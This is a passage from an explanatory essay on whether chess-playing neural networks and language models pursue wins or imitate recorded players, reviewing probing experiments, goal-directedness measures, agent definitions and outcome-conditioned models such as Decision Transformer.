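The ratings in the first two changed rows have an uncertainty of about 8 to 9 points. The best version's 17-point gain is the highest of several, so part of it may be luck. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, and longer training might have changed more.

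The self-play training mostly promoted moves that were already likely under BT4. It never corrected a wrong choice when BT4 had given the winning move a probability below 5%. So in this case, a network trained to imitate a search aimed at winning played very similarly to versions of it trained directly to win. Their games alone would be poor evidence of which training a network had received.

The version trained on puzzle solutions became much better at puzzles and much worse at playing full games. Puzzles always contain a winning move, whereas most positions in a game do not. This is a reason for caution about the studies of look-ahead, which rely mainly on puzzles, because a network can have a mechanism for finding forced wins and still be poor at winning games.

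### Networks trained on human games

For models that learned only from human game records, the evidence is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues mapped the activations in ChessFormer's last layer so that similar activations sat close together, then coloured each point by Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. Positions where one side was clearly winning grouped together, separate from the openings. They concluded that the network represents which side has the advantage.

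The map shows that the activations vary with who is winning, but not that the network uses this information to choose a move. Clearly won positions also differ from openings in other ways, such as how many pieces each side has left, and a network that tracks the board would represent those differences anyway. A stronger test would change the activations thought to encode who is winning and check whether the network's moves change.

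Estimating who is winning would also help ChessFormer predict the result, even if it didn't use the estimate to choose moves, because its training records end with "1-0" or "0-1". GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct almost always had a lost position when it wrote "1-0" as Black, so it must also have had some information about who was winning, but it may have used that information only to predict where the record would end.

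Experiments that used probes to read Stockfish's evaluation from Maia-2's activations provide slightly more direct evidence, but they did not test whether Maia-2's choice of move depends on that evaluation.

A limited literature search found no probes for values or future moves in Chess-GPT or similar language models. The published work concerns the board and, in Karvonen's case, the players' skill. Balogh and Jelasity probed for the board, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) broke a chess model's activations down into features and judged the features by how well they recovered the pieces' positions. This work does not show whether the models look ahead.

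The method used on Leela would need some changes for Chess-GPT, which processes characters and has no separate activations for each square. Researchers could instead train a probe on positions where the opponent has only one sensible reply to the player's next move, and have it predict the player's move after that reply. As with the skill probe, a model trained on random legal games would make a good baseline, since predicting random moves doesn't require planning. If the probe did much better on Chess-GPT, researchers could remove the information the probe found and check whether Chess-GPT's next move got worse.

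To test whether the model chooses moves for their results, researchers would have to make one continuation look worse while leaving the others alone, as Lin and colleagues did when they made a pawn appear defended. If the model then avoided that continuation, its choice would depend on where the move leads. Steering the whole network towards "White is winning" might not distinguish such a model from a pure imitator, since both could start playing like someone who is ahead, for example by exchanging pieces.

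Even if Chess-GPT failed both tests, stronger language models might pass them, because Chess-GPT may be too small and too weak to have learned much look-ahead. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays considerably better, but only OpenAI could run such tests on it.

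## Whether skilled prediction counts as pursuing a win

Researchers and philosophers might fully understand a chess model's calculations and still disagree about whether it pursues a win, because they have different standards for what counts as having a goal, and the same model can meet some of them but not others.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may say a system has goals when saying so helps us predict its behaviour, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct often meets this loose standard. An opponent who assumes it is trying to win should expect it to capture an unprotected queen, and can predict this without knowing anything about language models.

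But if usefulness for prediction is what counts, the better assumption should be that these models play like the players in the game record, because it fits both ordinary games and cases where the models don't seem to play to win. Someone who assumed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays to win would have been wrong about its reply to the Bongcloud, and someone who assumed the same of Chess-GPT would have overestimated it after random openings.

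MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how well a system's choices fit the hypothesis that it is trying to obtain some payoff, compared with random guessing. To allow for imperfect choices, the hypothesis gives each option d a probability proportional to

exp(β × U(d)),

where U(d) is the expected payoff of the option and β is the system's reliability. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes more and more probable. The researchers use whichever β predicts the actual choices best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this gives to the choices, minus the average for random guessing.

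In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best β reproduces these percentages, and the probabilities predicted for the mouse's choices then have an average logarithm of −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

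Suppose a chess position has two moves, one winning and one losing. A model plays the winning move 80% of the time when the headers describe strong players, but only 20% of the time when they describe beginners, because most beginners would play the losing move. In the strong players' games it scores 0.19, the same as the mouse. It also scores 0.19 in the beginners' games, because β can be negative, so consistently favoring the losing move counts as much as consistently favoring the winning one. (MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such scores a minus sign.) Over equal numbers of both kinds of game, the model plays the winning move half the time and scores zero.

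A researcher could therefore find this model goal-directed or not, depending on which prompts they chose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the view that such judgments depend on the observer.

For chess models, the measure is also limited because it compares playing to win with playing at random, and a model that imitates strong players will easily look more purposeful than a random mover. To separate imitation from pursuing a win, a researcher would have to test whether the payoff hypothesis predicts the language model's moves better than a good model of human play, such as Maia-2.

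MacDermott and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. While a chess model is learning, its predictions have no effect on the games, which ended before training began. The model's predictions affect the result of a game only when a program plays them as moves.

### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) sets a stricter standard, based on how a system works. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

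To count as searching, a chess model would have to score candidate moves and choose among them by those scores. Experiments on Leela's networks found parts of this process, but a language model trained on human games could instead be reproducing moves that the human players found by searching.

If researchers found that a network searches, they would still have to identify the search's objective. A network might predict a grandmaster's move by scoring several plans on how likely a grandmaster would be to choose each one. That network would be an optimizer, but its objective would be to match the player, so it would choose a losing move wherever the player probably would.

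### Changing the rules

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of its examples, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there, but it would go left if it learned that experimenters had started putting the cheese on the left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

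A matching test for chess is to change the rules so that a player wins by losing all their pieces. Someone who wanted to win would start giving pieces away. But the definition only requires a system to adapt if it becomes aware of the change, and Chess-GPT can't be informed of it because it takes only moves as input. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct takes English as input, so a prompt could explain the new rule. If the model then gave its pieces away, it might be imitating a person who had just read the rule, or continuing in the style of recorded games of this variant, which people do play. The result would show that the model can produce a player who adapts, but not that it pursues a win on every prompt.

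Some programs that clearly play to win would fail the test too. Stockfish, for example, can't play variants in which a side wins by something other than checkmate. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a thermostat's heater is changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Chess programmers similarly modified Stockfish to make Fairy-Stockfish, which plays many variants.

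Kenton and colleagues treat networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. By their definition, such a network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the network together with its training is one.

The definition separates Chess-GPT from Leela when applied to their whole training processes. Training would produce the same Chess-GPT if the rules of chess changed but the game records didn't, and a different one if the records changed. Leela learns from games against itself, so a new rule would change the results it learns from and therefore its moves. By this standard, Leela's training is directed at winning and Chess-GPT's at matching the records. This standard gives the clearest answer of all, but only about how developers made each network, not about what the finished network does during a game.

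Mészáros and colleagues came closest to running a rule-change experiment. They trained a network to copy Stockfish's best moves, then tested it on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate as usual, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. The network's only input was the board, so it had no information about the new rule. It finished last in a tournament with five levels of Fairy-Stockfish.

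The paper reports that the network played better with the new goal than with the usual one, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. However, the results for each pairing add up to only 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colors. Black was also the easier side to play. Black won 61% of the games between engines, and 59% of the network's 76 wins came as Black. The advantage of playing Black is therefore enough to explain the network's better results with the new goal.

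Horde is also a weak test because taking undefended pawns is usually good in ordinary chess, so habits learned there remain useful. Finishing last doesn't show that the network had no goal either, because unfamiliar positions alone made it weaker. In Fischer random chess, where checkmate still decides the game, it fell from third place out of six to fifth. A variant in which players win by losing all their pieces would be more informative, because habits from ordinary chess would produce bad moves.

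### Whether the goal belongs to the player in the text

Carlini argued that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays to make the text of the game record likely, not to win. This is an inference from how a network was trained to what it does after training. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this kind of inference a confusion of levels, since people can also be described as predictors of what they will sense next. The objection shows that a network trained on prediction could still pursue wins, but it is no evidence that such a network exists.

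The training method also counts against the claim that the model plays to make the text likely. A model with that aim might exchange pieces whenever it could, because moves are easier to predict in simple positions. Training does not encourage this, because the model's predictions never change the games it learns from. It improves the model's predictions, but the model need not aim at anything.

On another view, the goal belongs to the player whom the text implies. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting text can infer what the author believes and wants, and continue the text accordingly. As an illustration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author, and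 nothing in the text identified the author's type.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Halfway through a new article, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote statements from that type's set 89% of the time. Karvonen later used a skill probe and a skill vector in much the same way for chess players. Andreas concluded that the network could act like any one of the authors, but that the network as a whole was not an agent with something to communicate, since its articles contradicted one another.

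Writers who share this view often call the network a simulator. They compare it to the laws of physics, which produce people with goals but have none themselves. A good enough simulator could produce players with any aim, at any level of skill up to its own.

A network can consistently pursue a win for whichever side is to move, as Leela does when it plays both sides in training. The fact that a language model writes both players' moves therefore doesn't rule out that it is pursuing a win.

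Chess-GPT's weak play after random openings is better evidence for their view, since the network could have played better. But the steering experiment changed only how well the simulated player played, so it doesn't show whether the network represents what that player wants. Andreas describes a desire as a part of an agent's state that strongly affects its actions but doesn't depend on what it has observed. Nearly everyone in a collection of Lichess games wants to win, so the network doesn't need to represent this desire separately, and a probe for it would have no contrasting group of players to learn from.

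Researchers could create that contrast by training a model on an unlabelled mix of ordinary games and games in which a player wins by losing every piece. The simulated-player view predicts that the model would work out from the first moves which kind of game it was in, and then protect its pieces or give them away. If researchers could then steer it from one aim to the other without changing how skilfully it played, they would have found something like the simulated player's goal.

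### Prediction can take more skill than play

In 2020, Slate Star Codex described GPT-2 as predicting how the chess masters in its data would continue the game, and therefore choosing its move with the same heuristics the masters would use. Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), rejects the inference that the model would use the same heuristics, because predicting what someone does can be harder than doing it.

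One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Anyone who can multiply can write such a list, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is much harder. Another is text that took its author hours or days to write, which the model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation for each word. In chess, a player may think for ten minutes about a move that the model must predict in a fraction of a second.

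The same applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person by guessing which errors that person would make. Guessing correctly doesn't make her equally prone to error. To predict exactly when a beginner will leave the queen to be taken, a model might have to detect the threat and also infer that the beginner will miss it. Maia-2 behaves somewhat like this, since it often represents a threat at low ratings and still predicts the blunder.

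One reader objected that nobody disputes that the training task is prediction, but the title makes a claim about what the trained network is, and the post hardly argues for that. Others disputed the statement that the task is harder than being a human, because a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting text roughly may well be easier than being a person. The critics largely accept a weaker claim, that training continues to reward improvement after a model has reached the level of the people it learned from. A commenter in 2024 thought even this had little practical relevance anymore, since developers no longer train their models on human text alone. Posts on the forum LessWrong were still citing Yudkowsky's argument in May 2026.

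Chess models trained only on human games suit the original question well. ChessFormer 1000 became stronger than the players whose games it learned from, but it could have done so without deeper understanding, by choosing the moves most of them would play. A more direct test would be to retrain only the network's output layer to choose Stockfish's moves, as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2. If the network then played far above a rating of 1,450, learning to predict weak players probably taught it more chess than they knew. Retraining would also teach it some chess, so the test would need a comparison with a network trained only on random legal games and then retrained in the same way.

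None of this would give the model a goal. An actress who plays chess better than her character may not care whether the character wins. If Yudkowsky is right, though, the strength of the players a model simulates is a risky guide to how well the model can play at its best.

### Adding a win to the prompt

A prompt can also state who wins, and a model that uses this information falls between imitation and the pursuit of a win. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a move in games that the player went on to win:

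P(move | history, win) = P(move | history) × P(win | history, move) / P(win | history)

The first factor is what an ordinary imitator predicts. The second is the share of such games that players win after making the move. The last term is the same for every move, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose players choose a solid move 70% of the time and win half of those games. The other 30% of the time, they set a trap and win 70% of those games. For simplicity, the example has no draws.

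| Move | Played | Won after the move | Product | Probability given a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid move | 70% | 50% | 0.35 | 62.5% |
| Trap | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 37.5% |

Conditioning the model on a win raises the probability of the trap only from 30% to 37.5%. If the model samples its moves from these probabilities, its chance of winning rises from 56% to 57.5%. A player who wanted to win and knew these figures would set the trap every time and win 70% of the games. Near temperature 0, the conditioned model would never set the trap, because the solid move is still more probable.

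Conditioning on a win makes blunders much less likely but does little to favor the best of several decent moves. Suppose players blunder 10% of the time and win 5% of their games after a blunder, compared with 50% after other moves. A win in the prompt then lowers the probability of a blunder to about 1%, and a loss raises it to about 17%.

The use of temperature 0 may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played almost equally well with both colors in Acher's trial, even though the prompt listed a win for White. At that setting, a blunder with a probability of 17% is no more likely to appear than one with a probability of 1%, as long as a better move remains the most probable. The model may also have made little use of the listed result. Distinguishing these explanations would require games at temperature 1 or, better, the move probabilities themselves.

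The trap's 70% success rate also depends on opponents falling for it. Suppose four out of five do, and the player wins 85% of games against them but only 10% against the rest. If the solid move still wins half the time against opponents who see the trap, an ordinary imitator wins 38% of its games against them. The model conditioned on a win wins only 35%, because it sets the trap more often.

Some networks that imitate human players already estimate both factors in the formula. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* outputs the probability of each move and, separately, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A program could multiply the probability of each move by the chance of winning from the position it leads to. The network also takes the opponent's rating as input, so its estimated chance of winning after setting the trap should be lower against a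 strong opponent. If that chance were calculated for an opponent certain to see the trap, the program in the example would set it only about 8% of the time.

### Lucky wins

Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a general method for choosing actions by conditioning on a desired outcome. Developers train a transformer on records of situations, actions and the rewards that followed. They then give it a high target reward, and it predicts the action that would accompany that reward. A chess model whose training records begin with the result works in nearly the same way when a prompt starts with "1-0".

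*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such models can choose actions that did well only by luck. In its simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another, a gamble, gives 1 half the time and −6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. If the training data contains both actions equally often, a third of the rewards of 1 come from the gamble. A model given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportion.

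Chess has no built-in randomness, but for a player, the opponent's mistakes are a form of luck. When a model continues a record marked "1-0", that mark is evidence that Black will play badly enough to lose. This makes White's unsound attacks look better than they are, because such attacks worked in many of the games that White won.

Paster and colleagues also tested Decision Transformer on Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes failed to defend the rightmost column. Their own method scored 0.99 on a scale from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning). Decision Transformer scored lower, but the paper reports its best score inconsistently, as 0.8 in a table and as no more than 0.2 in the text.

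Their method groups the training games by how the player acted, ignoring chance events, and labels each group with its average result. The model's target is then an average instead of a single win. In the trap example, the two moves would be labeled 0.7 and 0.5, and a model with a target of 0.7 would always set the trap. That is the best choice against the opponents in the data, but still a bad one against an opponent who sees the trap.

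### Mistakes that the model won't make

A model conditioned on winning can also be too cautious. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues explain this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, because they usually fail to keep choosing diamonds. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart equally often. When it starts with a diamond, it chooses diamonds for the rest of the game, because everyone who won from there did so. It usually avoids the better plan because of mistakes that other players made but it would not make. It wins two-thirds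 of its games, compared with three-eighths for the random players and all of them for a perfect player.

In chess, this should affect sacrifices that need several exact moves afterwards. Most players who try one may get a later move wrong and lose. A model conditioned on winning would then avoid the sacrifice even if it could find every later move. It underestimates plans that depend on its own accuracy, and it also overestimates plans that depend on the opponent's mistakes.

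Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining solves the problem in a simplified setting. The model plays, developers train it on the games it won, and they repeat the process. In the example with the trap, each round multiplies the odds of the trap by 70/50, or 1.4. Its probability rises from 30% to 46% after two rounds, 70% after five and 93% after ten. The habits of the original players gradually stop mattering, and the model's choices come to depend on what wins. There is no particular round at which imitation ends and the pursuit of a win begins. (The proof assumes that the opponents don't change. Against opponents who see the trap, the model after ten rounds would win only 13% of its games.)

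They tested this on tic-tac-toe, with a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. It played against random moves, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half:

| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no result given | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Original, win given | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Retrained twice, no result given | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Retrained twice, win given | 0.83 | 0.68 |

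The original model had learned from every possible game, good and bad, but it played much better when the prompt gave a win as its target. Retraining improved it further. When moving first, the retrained model played better without a stated win than the original had with one, so some of its tendency to win no longer depended on the prompt. It did not improve when moving second without a stated win, and it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

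Douglas and colleagues also discuss a problem that affects imitation even without a stated result. A person acts on information that the record doesn't contain, and a model that imitates the action later treats it as evidence of that information. In chess, this information includes the player's calculations. A strong player who sacrifices a rook has probably seen a win, but a model may produce the sacrifice only because it is plausible and then continue as if the win were there. In a game that Carlini published, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached a strong position, gave up a rook to attack the king and lost because the attack didn't work. That fits the explanation, though people also lose games this way.

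### A test for chess models

No published chess study seems to have prompted a model with the same moves after "1-0" and after "0-1", although Noever and colleagues' models would suit such a test.

A model can learn to use a label only if the label varied in training. Badanin found that asking CHSM8 for strong or weak play did not change how well it played, because all its training games came from players rated 2,200 or higher. Game results don't have this problem, since almost any large collection of games contains many wins and losses for both sides.

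If a model conditions on the result label, White's blunders should be much less probable after "1-0" than after "0-1", White's traps should be slightly more probable, and the choice between equally sound moves should be nearly the same. If the model pursues a win for the side to move, the label should make no difference. The label would also make no difference if the model had never learned to use it, so the researchers should first check that changing the label affects something else, such as how soon the model ends the game.
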